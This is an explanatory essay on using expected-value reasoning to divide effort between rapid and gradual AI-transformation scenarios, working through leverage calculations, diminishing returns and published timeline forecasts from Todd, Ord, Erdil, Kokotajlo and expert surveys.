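# Expected-value decisions when AI may change the world rapidly or gradually

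## The decision and its parts

Artificial intelligence may change the world within a few years or over several decades. A student choosing a degree, a worker saving for old age and a campaigner pressing for a law all have to commit time or money long before they know which. One standard way to compare such choices is by expected value. The person lists the ways the future could go, judges how likely each one is and how well each choice would turn out in it, and takes the choice with the best average outcome, weighted by likelihood. The method comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty.

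Transformative AI means AI able to cause change on the scale of a civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. In the rapid scenario, this change comes within a few years. In the gradual scenario, AI spreads over decades, and institutions, jobs and markets change but remain recognisable. A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches some named threshold, although many people use the word for a single year.

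Informed people hold very different AI timelines. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares two in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a new country of highly intelligent people would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave 2045 as his median date for the full automation of remote work.

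### Probability, value and leverage

Take one person with a fixed stock of effort, say the next ten years of working life, and suppose that only the rapid and the gradual scenario are possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* divides a problem like this into acts, which the person can perform, states, which lie outside the person's control, and outcomes, which follow from an act and a state together. Here the scenarios are the states. A probability usually means the person's degree of belief, and a value is a number for how good an outcome is. The expected value of an act is then

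EV(act) = Σ (probability of each outcome, given the act) × (value of that outcome).

The encyclopedia's example is deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying it is worth 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry. Carrying it has an expected value of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should carry it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, the walker ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected value, 4.4 compared with 4. The decision therefore depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on their order. Someone who believes only that work on AI "matters more" in the rapid scenario cannot complete the calculation without estimating how much more.

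Leverage supplies that number. It is the value of the outcome if the person acts minus its value if the person does not, with the scenario held fixed. Write p for the probability of a scenario and L for the leverage in it. Subtracting the expected value of doing nothing from the expected value of acting leaves

gain from acting = p(rapid) × L(rapid) + p(gradual) × L(gradual).

Each product is a scenario's weight, and these weights should guide the effort. The sum no longer includes how good or bad a scenario would be regardless of what anyone does, so a catastrophe that nobody can influence has a weight of zero, however likely it is.

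The following numbers are invented, and the rest of the section uses them.

| | Rapid scenario | Gradual scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Value if the person does nothing | 40 | 100 |
| Value if the person aims all effort at this scenario | 44 | 101 |
| Leverage | 4 | 1 |
| Scenario weight | 1.0 | 0.75 |

The gradual scenario is three times as likely but has the smaller weight. This could happen if governments and thousands of other people would take up the same work over several decades, so that one more person working on it now would make little difference. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, made this point about AI safety research. He granted that AI was much more likely to come late than soon, but denied that this settled where the next researcher should work. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026),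 which uses "leverage" in much the same sense, warns that a large enough gap in probability can also outweigh a gap in leverage. If the rapid scenario had a probability of 0.1 in the example, its weight would be 0.4, against 0.9 for the gradual scenario, despite its fourfold advantage in leverage.

Some of the public disagreement about timelines may arise because people focus on different rows of this table. Ord notes that people who stress short timelines often mean that rapid change has a decent chance of happening and would matter enormously, while those with more conservative views mean that a wait of ten or twenty years is more likely. Both claims are true under his own forecast.

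### Two rules for dividing the effort

Let x be the share of effort that the person aims at the rapid scenario, and let the rest go to the gradual one. Suppose that work aimed at one scenario achieves nothing in the other, and that returns are constant, so that half the effort earns half the gain. Then

gain = 1.0x + 0.75(1 − x) = 0.75 + 0.25x.

This rises linearly with x, so the best choice is x = 1, which puts all the effort into the rapid scenario for a gain of 1.0. An even split gives 0.875. Dividing the effort by probability alone, with 25% for the rapid scenario and 75% for the gradual one, gives about 0.81. Under constant returns, it is always best to put all the effort into the scenario with the greatest weight.

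The break-even probability is the one at which the two weights are equal. If p is the probability of the rapid scenario, then 4p = 1 × (1 − p), which gives p = 0.2. In general, the break-even probability is L(gradual) divided by the sum of the two leverages, so it is 0.5 when the leverages are equal and about 0.09 when leverage is ten times as large in the rapid scenario. The advice reverses between p = 0.19 and p = 0.21, but someone unsure which is right loses little by choosing wrongly. At 0.21 the weights are 0.84 and 0.79, so the wrong choice loses only 0.05. Errors lose more far from the break-even value, where the advice is also less likely to reverse.

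The assumption that work aimed at one scenario is useless in the other is too strict. In the forum discussion of Ord's essay, *Broad timelines*, one commenter argues that work aimed at short timelines tends to keep much of its use if change comes late, while work aimed at long timelines keeps less of its use if change comes early. Suppose the person's rapid-scenario work has a leverage of 0.3 in the gradual scenario. The break-even equation becomes 4p + 0.3(1 − p) = 1 − p, and the break-even probability falls from 0.2 to about 0.15.

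Constant returns often fail, because the first people on a problem take the easiest parts of it. A common model of diminishing returns is the logarithm, which suits problems of very uncertain difficulty: each doubling of effort adds the same amount. The quantity to maximise is now

1.0 × ln(x) + 0.75 × ln(1 − x).

At the best split, a little more effort is worth the same on either side, since otherwise moving some across would help. The derivative of ln(x) is 1/x, so the condition is 1.0/x = 0.75/(1 − x), which gives x = 1.0/1.75, or about 0.57, a split of 57 to 43. The formula is useless when one side gets no effort, because the logarithm of zero would make total neglect infinitely bad, but it gives sensible results for any split that someone might seriously consider.

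The same rule covers any number of scenarios. Each gets a share of the effort equal to its weight divided by the sum of the weights. A short proof follows the manner of the lecture notes *CS 8803 Sequence Prediction*. If q is the correct set of shares and x is any proposed set, the proposal falls short of the correct split by an amount proportional to Σ q ln(q/x). This sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when x equals q. *Timelines to what?*, an essay on policy careers, rescales its weights to 100% in the same way for four successive periods.

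The effect of leverage depends on where it enters the calculation. In *Optimal Investment Policies for the Horse Race Model*, Ferguson and Gilstein (1985) proved both kinds of rule for a gambler who may back several horses, exactly one of which will win. A gambler who values every dollar equally should bet everything on the horse with the highest product of probability and odds, or bet nothing if even that bet loses on average. A gambler who values the logarithm of final wealth should split the stake in proportion to each horse's probability of winning, whatever the exact odds, provided they are generous enough to make staking everything worthwhile. In one of their examples, three horses have chances of 10, 30 and 60% and return $100, $10 and $1.50 per dollar bet. The gambler with logarithmic values bets 10, 30 and 60% of the money on them, and would bet the same if the first horse returned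 $1,000.

Because ln(4x) = ln(4) + ln(x), leverage that multiplies the effort inside the logarithm only adds a constant, which cannot affect the best x. The person in the example should then split 25 to 75. If leverage multiplies the logarithm itself, as in the calculation above, the split is 57 to 43. In the first case, work is four times as productive in the rapid scenario, but each doubling of what it produces is worth the same in both scenarios. In the second, each doubling is worth four times as much in the rapid scenario. Leverage as a difference in the value of the outcome fits the second case, though someone who estimates it by asking how productive they would be may have the first in mind without noticing.

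The all-or-nothing rule is usually the one that applies to a single person. *The one charity theorem* gives the argument for donors. Even if returns to a cause diminish, they hardly diminish over the range of one small gift, so the whole gift should go to the cause with the highest marginal return. The argument also covers time. The reference page *Philanthropic diversification* traces the case for a single charity to a 1997 article by Steven Landsburg, and notes the exception for very large gifts and very small charities.

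The two rules are then compatible. Suppose a field already devotes 700 person-years to the rapid scenario and 300 to the gradual one, with logarithmic returns to the total in each. One more person-year adds about 1.0/700 = 0.0014 on the rapid side and 0.75/300 = 0.0025 on the gradual side. A newcomer should therefore work entirely on the gradual scenario, even though its weight is lower, because the field already puts 70% of its effort into the rapid scenario, more than the 57% it should. Ord gives similar advice in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), saying that a community should make sure somebody covers each plausible period, but that each individual need not hedge across all of them.

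The argument is hard to apply in practice because nobody seems to know the present split. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests that someone should measure it. The argument also fails when one person accounts for a large part of the total. A household, for example, controls all of its own savings, so each further dollar brings a smaller return.

### Planning for the average date

Merging the two scenarios into one expected date can produce a plan that fits neither. Suppose civilisation-scale change will come in either 3 years or 30, with even odds. The average is 16.5 years, but a plan that pays off in year 16 would be thirteen years late if change comes in year 3. If change comes in year 30, whatever the plan built will have had fourteen years to become outdated.

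*The Flaw of Averages* (Savage, 2002) describes a statistician who drowns while wading a river with an average depth of three feet. It also describes a real case from 1997, when the US Weather Service forecast that the Red River in North Dakota would crest at 49 feet. That figure was an average, but officials in Grand Forks planned for that height. The river passed 50 feet, broke the dikes and drove 50,000 people from their homes. The mathematics behind such cases is Jensen's inequality. Savage's *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta* explains that when a result depends nonlinearly on an uncertain quantity, the average result differs from the result at the average quantity.

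Suppose change is equally likely to come in year 3 or year 30, and a plan is worth 10 if change comes within five years of the date it aims at and nothing otherwise. A plan for either year 3 or year 30 has an expected value of 5, while a plan for year 16 has an expected value of 0. This result depends on how a plan's value falls as its error grows. If the loss grew with the square of the error, year 16.5 would be the best choice, because missing by 13.5 years every time would lose less than missing by 27 years half the time. Aiming for the average date fails when a plan that misses by thirteen years loses nearly all its value. That seems the more usual case for a degree or a campaign, but it has to be checked for each plan.

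Planning only for the most likely period has a similar problem. Ord takes the full forecast published by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and groups it by US presidential term. It gives transformative AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. A plan that assumed arrival in the next term, the most likely one, would probably be wrong.

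### Three things called bimodal

A bimodal distribution has two peaks. People call AI forecasts bimodal in three senses, which have different consequences for a plan.

A bimodal forecast may concern the arrival date, in which case it puts high probability on the next few years, little on the years after that, and then more again. One respondent in the online discussion *To what extent is your AGI timeline bimodal or otherwise* suggests that a forecast might be uneven because either deep learning, the current method of training large neural networks, will be enough, or only a major scientific breakthrough can clear a roadblock. But the respondent adds that the breakthrough could come at any time, so it makes no second peak. That reasoning produces one peak and a long tail, as in the published forecasts that Ord collects. Kokotajlo's forecast peaks in 2028, has its median in 2030, and leaves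 a one-in-ten chance for some date after 2050. Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years.

If that shape is right, the planner creates the "rapid" and "gradual" scenarios by dividing a continuous curve. Cotton-Barratt, who also used two periods, called his cut-off somewhat arbitrary and said that moving it doesn't change the structure of the analysis. But a later cut-off does affect the inputs. It makes the early scenario more likely and probably lowers the average leverage in it, because the scenario then includes years when more people will be at work.

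The word may instead describe how much will have changed by a fixed date. Someone can think that the world in 2038 will be either almost unrecognisable or fairly familiar, with little chance of anything between. If the transition is abrupt, it will either have happened by a given day or not, so even a single-peaked distribution over arrival dates yields two peaks in the amount of change. If the transition is slow, intermediate amounts of change become more likely. *Why I do not have bimodal prediction on future value* considers a related question, whether the future will turn out nearly worthless or nearly ideal. It puts more probability on the middle, partly because its author expects a more gradual build-up and a future of compromise among many parties. The second sense of the word, the amount of change by a fixed date, is the relevant one for choosing between the rapid and gradual scenarios,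 and it depends on the transition's speed as much as on its date.

Lastly, the word may describe the forecasters. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he had emailed, and found two clusters of belief. Experts in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while those in the other see it as an agent that will develop drives of its own. These are views about risk, and Field did not ask for arrival dates. The evidence for the clusters is a set of correlations between answers, which would also appear if opinions lay on a single range from relaxed to worried.

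Even if forecasters were split into two camps, a person's own forecast would not need to have two peaks. Someone who trusts both camps equally can average their distributions, and the result has two peaks only if each camp is confident and their predictions are far apart. The 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra had very different medians but still overlapped a great deal.

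### Actions that change the probabilities

The sums above took the probability of each scenario as given. That is reasonable for a student choosing a degree, but a campaign to slow AI development aims at the probabilities themselves. Insurance economists draw the same line. McGuire, Pratt and Zeckhauser analyse spending whose whole purpose is "to change the probabilities for the better", which the field calls self-protection; a sprinkler limits the damage from a fire, while rewiring the house makes a fire less likely. The general formula for expected value already allows for this, since it takes the probability of each outcome given the act. The shortcut through leverage needs an extra term. If the act moves an amount d of probability from the rapid to the gradual scenario,

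gain = p(rapid) × L(rapid) + p(gradual) × L(gradual) + d × [V(gradual) − V(rapid)],

where p is the probability before the act and V is the value of the whole outcome once the person has acted.

The total value of each scenario, 40 for rapid change and 100 for gradual change in the example, matters again when an action changes their probabilities. A campaign that has no effect within either scenario but shifts one percentage point of probability from rapid to gradual change gains 0.01 × (100 − 40) = 0.6. It would have to shift about 1.7 points to match the 1.0 available from working inside the rapid scenario. Whether the campaign is a gain or a loss now depends on which scenario the person considers better overall, a judgement the leverage calculation did not require. Someone who expects rapid change to bring early cures and great wealth, and who values that scenario at 120, should count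 the same campaign as a loss of 0.2.

Another commenter on *Broad timelines* thinks people concerned about AI risk do too much research on making AI safe and too little to lengthen timelines, because the research is less likely to succeed in time if change is rapid. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He concedes that a moratorium could backfire by provoking a backlash or by letting computing power accumulate until it ends. If so, d might be smaller than the moratorium's supporters hope, or negative.

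## The forecast that AI transforms the world by about 2030 or slows down

The expected value of preparing for rapid change depends on how likely that change is and when it would happen. One influential way to estimate this is to look at the resources behind AI progress. Companies have increased their computing power, spending and research staff so quickly that they probably cannot keep up the pace much beyond 2030. The argument is that either AI becomes transformative by about then, or progress slows and the chance of a breakthrough in any given year falls. Most versions forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost all cognitive tasks better than people, rather than the wider changes of the rapid scenario, which might follow months or years later.

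### From fast growth to a limit

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a widely read account of the growth. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of his series *Situational Awareness*, he advised readers to count orders of magnitude (tenfold increases) in the resources behind a model. He compared GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to a preschooler, and pointed to the progress made in the four years to GPT-4. He also expected AI that could do AI research to speed up the development of its successors, creating a feedback loop.

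For ten years, developers had increased the computing power used to train leading models more than fourfold a year. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued that limits on chips, electricity and the share of the economy spent on training would prevent this growth from continuing beyond this decade. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy ones. He summarized his view as "this decade or bust", though by "bust" he meant only a lower probability of AGI per year.

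Benjamin Todd sets out the whole argument in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. The computing power used for training has grown about fourfold each year, and better algorithms have made each unit of it about three times as effective each year. Together, these gains increase what Todd calls effective compute twelvefold a year. If the trend continues, by about 2028 a company could train a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, an increase as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

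After that, the limits begin to constrain growth. Money is the more flexible limit. A training run of the 2028 size would cost about $10 billion, and leading AI companies already earn over $100 billion a year combined. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions, which they could afford only if their revenue also reached trillions.

Chips are a harder limit. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes all the leading AI chips. It has been able to expand their supply quickly because its most advanced factories used to make mostly mobile phone chips. AI chips now take up about half of that capacity. One more doubling would use it up, and growth would then depend on new factories, which need lithography machines that only ASML makes. Todd thinks world chip output might grow by only 20% a year from 2029. If each chip also improved by 30% a year, the computing power available for AI would grow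 by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56 a year, compared with about 3 now. The leading developers can still grow for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing power, since Epoch AI estimates that together they probably use less than half of it.

The supply of researchers is limited too. Each discovery makes the next one harder, so a steady rate of progress needs an exponentially growing workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and no company can repeat that tenfold growth many times. Todd expects such growth to last until the end of the decade. He estimates that if growth in computing power and staff slows sharply, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

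The limits on growth imply that the yearly chance of AGI is highest before about 2030, but they don't determine how large that chance is. To estimate it, Todd extrapolates trends. In coding, AI research and cybersecurity, models can complete with 80% reliability tasks that take a person about three hours. That length has doubled every four months since 2024, and if the trend continued, models would manage month-long tasks in 2028. AI revenue has more than tripled each year. At that rate it would reach $10 trillion in about 2030, and Todd guesses that systems earning so much could do most remote work.

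Todd also gives what he considers the best argument against his view. AI models are easiest to train on problems with answers that a computer can check, but most professional jobs involve long projects with unclear goals and a lot of context. If coding is half of a software engineer's job, making coding ten times faster only about doubles the engineer's output. AI would then remain a tool, investors would lose interest, and progress would slow before AGI. Todd estimates roughly a 40% chance of transformative effects within a few years, a 30% chance that they arrive somewhat later but before 2036, and a 30% chance of everything else. He says these figures can move by 25 percentage points "depending on the day".

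### Turning yearly chances into a forecast

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of reaching AGI is 10% in each year from 2027 to 2030, provided nobody has reached it earlier, and 3% in each year afterwards. The probability of getting through a run of years without AGI is the product of the yearly probabilities of not reaching it, so

P(AGI by the end of 2030) = 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34

P(AGI by the end of 2040) = 1 − 0.9⁴ × 0.97¹⁰ = 0.52.

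The fall from 10% to 3% is close to what Todd's estimate of the slowdown implies. If AGI is equally likely to require any given amount of further progress, the chance in each year is proportional to the progress made in that year. Stretching two years of progress over five to seven would cut a 10% yearly chance to between 4% and 2.9%. The size of the cut has a large effect on the later years:

| Yearly chance after 2030 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 | Year in which the total passes 50% |
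|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 34% | 52% | 2039 |
| 5% | 34% | 61% | 2036 |
| 10% (no slowdown) | 34% | 77% | 2033 |

The forecast has only one peak, although "by 2030 or slowdown" suggests two. The probability that AGI arrives in a particular year is the probability that it hasn't arrived earlier, multiplied by the probability that it arrives that year if it hasn't already. In the first row of the table, this gives 10% for 2027, 7.3% for 2030, 2.0% for 2031 and 1.5% for 2040. The probability is highest at the start, drops sharply after 2030 and then declines slowly for decades, with a one-in-ten chance that AGI doesn't arrive until 2092 or later.

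A second peak would appear only if the yearly chance of transformation, given that it hasn't happened yet, rose again. If that chance went from 3% to 8% in 2036, the overall probability of transformation in a single year would rise from 1.7% for 2035 to 4.5% for 2036. A war over Taiwan might cause this by destroying the chip factories there and delaying progress until other countries had built replacements. An international pause with a fixed end date might also cause it.

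The yearly chance of AGI can also fall while computing power keeps growing as fast as ever. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to two theories. Under one, today's methods are nearly sufficient and the yearly chance of AGI is 20%; under the other, they lack something important and the chance is 2%. The forecaster's yearly chance starts at 11%. After four years without AGI, the probability of the first theory has fallen to 31% and the yearly chance to 7.5%. If AI hasn't transformed the world by 2031, the forecaster should therefore expect a longer remaining wait than they do today, whether or not Todd and Patel are right about the limits on growth.

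### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Toby Ord, in his essay for Forethought, thinks it is a mistake to argue over short versus long timelines. He argues that everyone should instead hold a broad probability distribution, with an early peak and a long tail of later dates. He gives two reasons. First, well-informed people from several fields still disagree about the date. A narrow forecast would give very little credit to colleagues who know as much as the forecaster and may have noticed something the forecaster missed. Second, many of these experts have broad forecasts themselves, including those with a reputation for certainty.

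Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading figure in the short-timelines camp. Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His forecast peaks in 2028 and has a median of 2030, and he gives only a 27% chance that such AI arrives by 2028. Ord's own forecast has a median of 2038 and a range of 3 to 100 years, but it uses a different threshold. The AI must be doubling the rate of progress and be able to take over the world if it had the wrong goals.

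Disagreement among experts is a good reason to avoid a narrow forecast, but it is a weaker guide to the shape of a broad forecast. Ord says it would be reasonable to average the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil. The result would depend on which three people were chosen, and experts who read the same essays and work with the same colleagues may share their errors. The shape matters because broad forecasts with the same median can give quite different probabilities for the next few years.

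The 10%-then-3% example has a median of 2039, nearly the same as Ord's, but it gives a 34% chance for the years to 2030. Ord gives only about a one-in-five chance for the next five years. Converting his published figures into yearly chances gives an average of about 4% for those five years, 6 to 7% from then until 2038, and less than 2% afterwards. On those figures, the yearly chance of a breakthrough is highest in the 2030s, after Todd and Patel expect it to fall. Kokotajlo's figures do fit their argument, since they imply roughly 17% a year between 2028 and 2030 and an average of less than 8% a year over the following two decades.

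These differences can change a decision. The person in the earlier example has fourfold leverage in the rapid scenario and a break-even probability of 0.2. If only change within about five years counts as rapid, the 10%-then-3% forecast gives the rapid scenario about twice the weight of the gradual one (4 × 0.34 = 1.36, against 0.66), while Ord's forecast gives the two equal weight. Knowing only the person's median date would not be enough to tell which option they should choose.

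### Erdil's case for decades

In a 2025 essay, Erdil gives 2045 as his median date for the full automation of remote work. 80,000 Hours describes the essay as probably the most influential case against near-term AGI. Erdil prefers to extrapolate from revenue because no benchmark measures the ability to replace remote workers. People in jobs that could be done from home earn perhaps $20 trillion a year worldwide, and the sales of the chip designer Nvidia would reach that figure in seven or eight years if they kept growing exponentially.

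He doubts that they will. Internet companies doubled their combined revenue every year in the 1990s, then their growth rate fell about tenfold. If AI's growth rate falls by even 30% with each doubling, an eight-year deadline turns into one of decades.

Many forecasters who expect rapid change soon assume that AI will avoid this slowdown by first automating AI software research and then improving itself rapidly on existing chips. Erdil thinks this is unlikely. He argues that a researcher's job is as messy as other office jobs, so AI will not automate it much sooner. Research also needs experiments, which use computing power, and extra thinking cannot replace them indefinitely. He gave about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months without much growth in the stock of chips.

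He also doesn't expect early AI workers to be cheap. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at research tasks that need many steps. From this pattern, he expects the last jobs AI takes over to need at least as much computation as the human brains now doing them. The world would need about twenty years to install that much computation.

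Erdil still gave full automation within ten years a 30% chance. Together with his median, this implies a nearly constant chance of about 3.4% a year over two decades, without a peak before 2030. Even if progress slows, he sees no date after which AGI becomes much less likely, because he expects the economy to keep building chips and data centres and eventually have enough for AGI.

| | Threshold | Implied yearly chance at first | Implied yearly chance later |
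|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About 17%, 2028 to 2030 | Under 8%, 2030 to 2050 |
| Ord | Transformative AI | About 4% for five years, then 6–7% to 2038 | Under 2% |
| Erdil | All remote work automated | About 3.5%, 2025 to 2035 | About 3.3%, 2035 to 2045 |

Events to the end of 2026 count against part of Erdil's case, his expectation that growth in AI revenue would slow as revenue rose. Todd reports that revenue growth at the leading AI companies has instead accelerated, from 3 times in 2024 to 4.7 times in 2025 and a rate of 5.5 times in the first nine months of 2026. This is a different measure from Nvidia's sales, and the internet boom also looked like this until it ended. But someone who held Erdil's view in 2025 mainly because of the revenue trend should now have a shorter timeline. Ord notes that Erdil's forecast had already moved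 earlier since 2023, while Kokotajlo's had moved later.

### Whether computing power is the limit

Todd and Erdil both treat computing power as the main constraint on progress. In late 2026, two leading companies published evidence directly relevant to this claim.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text during the first stage of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan also disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Todd's figures imply about 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, so these models used at most about five times as much. Fourfold yearly growth since GPT-4's release in 2023 would have meant about 64 times as much.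 Some of these models still advanced the frontier of AI ability. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research, even if training runs grow little.

The word "most" allows for important exceptions. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Mythos also did unusually well for its date, and Todd says the leading explanation is a much larger pretraining run.

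OpenAI's record is similar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the company's pretraining loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Almost all the improvement came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason. Pretraining has since begun to improve again. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied models that developers publish for anyone to run. Among those with equal pretraining loss, ability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best such models.

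Gains made after pretraining can still depend on computing power, however. Developers teach models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts huge numbers of problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Because this took only a tiny fraction of all training computation in 2024, companies could expand it much faster than their total supply of chips. By late 2026 it took more than half, so they cannot do so again, and Todd expects it to grow at the same rate as the total supply from now on. The recent rise in ability may therefore include a large one-time gain, which would strengthen the slowdown argument.

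Algorithmic progress may also depend on growth in computing power, because some new methods help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. Estimates made while runs are growing will therefore exaggerate what the same research would achieve with a fixed supply of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the error with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations, and a year later trains a better one with 3 × 10²⁵. Its old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new algorithms appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. If the company instead ran the new algorithms with 10²⁵ operations, the old ones would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson believes the exaggeration is small in practice because companies measure their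 progress every few months, when runs have grown only a little. He asks them to publish the data that would settle the matter.

Some people with short timelines still expect computing power to affect the pace of AI progress. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting research on more capable models to 15% of companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year, but not prevent it.

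The second body of evidence concerns whether AI agents can do the work of AI researchers. If they can, the shortage of researchers that Todd expects in the early 2030s may never come. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish research tasks unaided. The estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

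A doubling in seven months is fast, but finishing tasks is only part of research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that Claude can match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but remains far behind them in choosing goals.

Even a large speed-up in one part of AI development has a modest effect on overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools made engineering at a leading company 1.6 times as fast, but AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall effect is smaller because engineering is only part of research labour, better algorithms depend on computing power for experiments as well as labour, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80% of progress.

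The evidence suggests that a drop to a 3% yearly chance after 2030 is too steep. Companies have gotten more progress from each unit of computing power than the size of training runs alone would suggest, and AI agents are starting to ease the shortage of researchers. This evidence also raises the chance of success before 2030. With yearly chances of 15% through 2030 and 5% afterwards, the example would give a 48% chance of success by the end of 2030 and 69% by the end of 2040. The limits on chip production remain, and nobody can observe their effect until chip factories run short of room to expand.

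### The newest forecasts

The heads of AI companies give the shortest timelines. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2026 that, if the exponential trend continued, AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in autumn 2024 that AGI was perhaps ten years away, and in June 2026 that it was "only a few years out". Their companies profit from such expectations, but the two men also see unreleased models before anyone else.

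The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, has no such products to sell. Todd reports that the group expects an automated coder between about 2027 and 2030, and AI better than human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years later. The group estimates that AI tools have roughly doubled the productivity of programmers at AI companies, and that on the current trend the gain would reach twentyfold in 2028. In its model, overall AI progress begins to accelerate noticeably at that point.

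Patel has stayed more cautious, giving even odds in June 2025 that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work. Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expected AGI "in the next decade or two" and thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. His main reason was that companies put so much effort into training models on particular skills, such as using a spreadsheet or a web browser. He argued that a system close to human learning ability would pick up these skills by itself, so this effort suggests that the companies do not expect such a system soon.

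AI has recently progressed faster than forecasters expected, at least in subjects where a computer can check the answers. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models had reached the top of the scale by September 2026. Epoch AI found that the best score on its general index of AI ability rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the previous two, with the acceleration beginning in April 2024. However, the research group METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, cannot write new tasks fast enough to keep up with the best models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Forecasters who extend these trends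 will therefore have less data to work from just as the period Todd considers decisive, 2028 to 2032, begins.

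## Expert surveys of slow, moderate and rapid progress

Forecasts built from trends in computing power and revenue depend on which trends the forecaster trusts. Another way to get probabilities is to ask many people and average their answers. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this with the Forecasting Research Institute in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 401 members of the American public and 38 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The survey took about eight hours, so the answers probably reflect more thought than an ordinary opinion poll.

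### Three scenarios for 2030

The researchers described three levels of AI ability at the end of 2030. An ability counts if some AI system is as reliable at it as a professional and costs no more, even if hardly anyone uses that system.

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Robots unload dishwashers in some homes, but people still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. In the moderate scenario, AI can do nearly all programming jobs that take a person up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work. It does years of research in months or days and manages a company as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots can fix the plumbing in any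 home in the world.

The table gives each group's average probabilities. The researchers combined the company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts".

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| AI experts | 38% | 46% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| General public | 41% | 41% | 18% |

Forecasts vary more within each group than between groups. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more.

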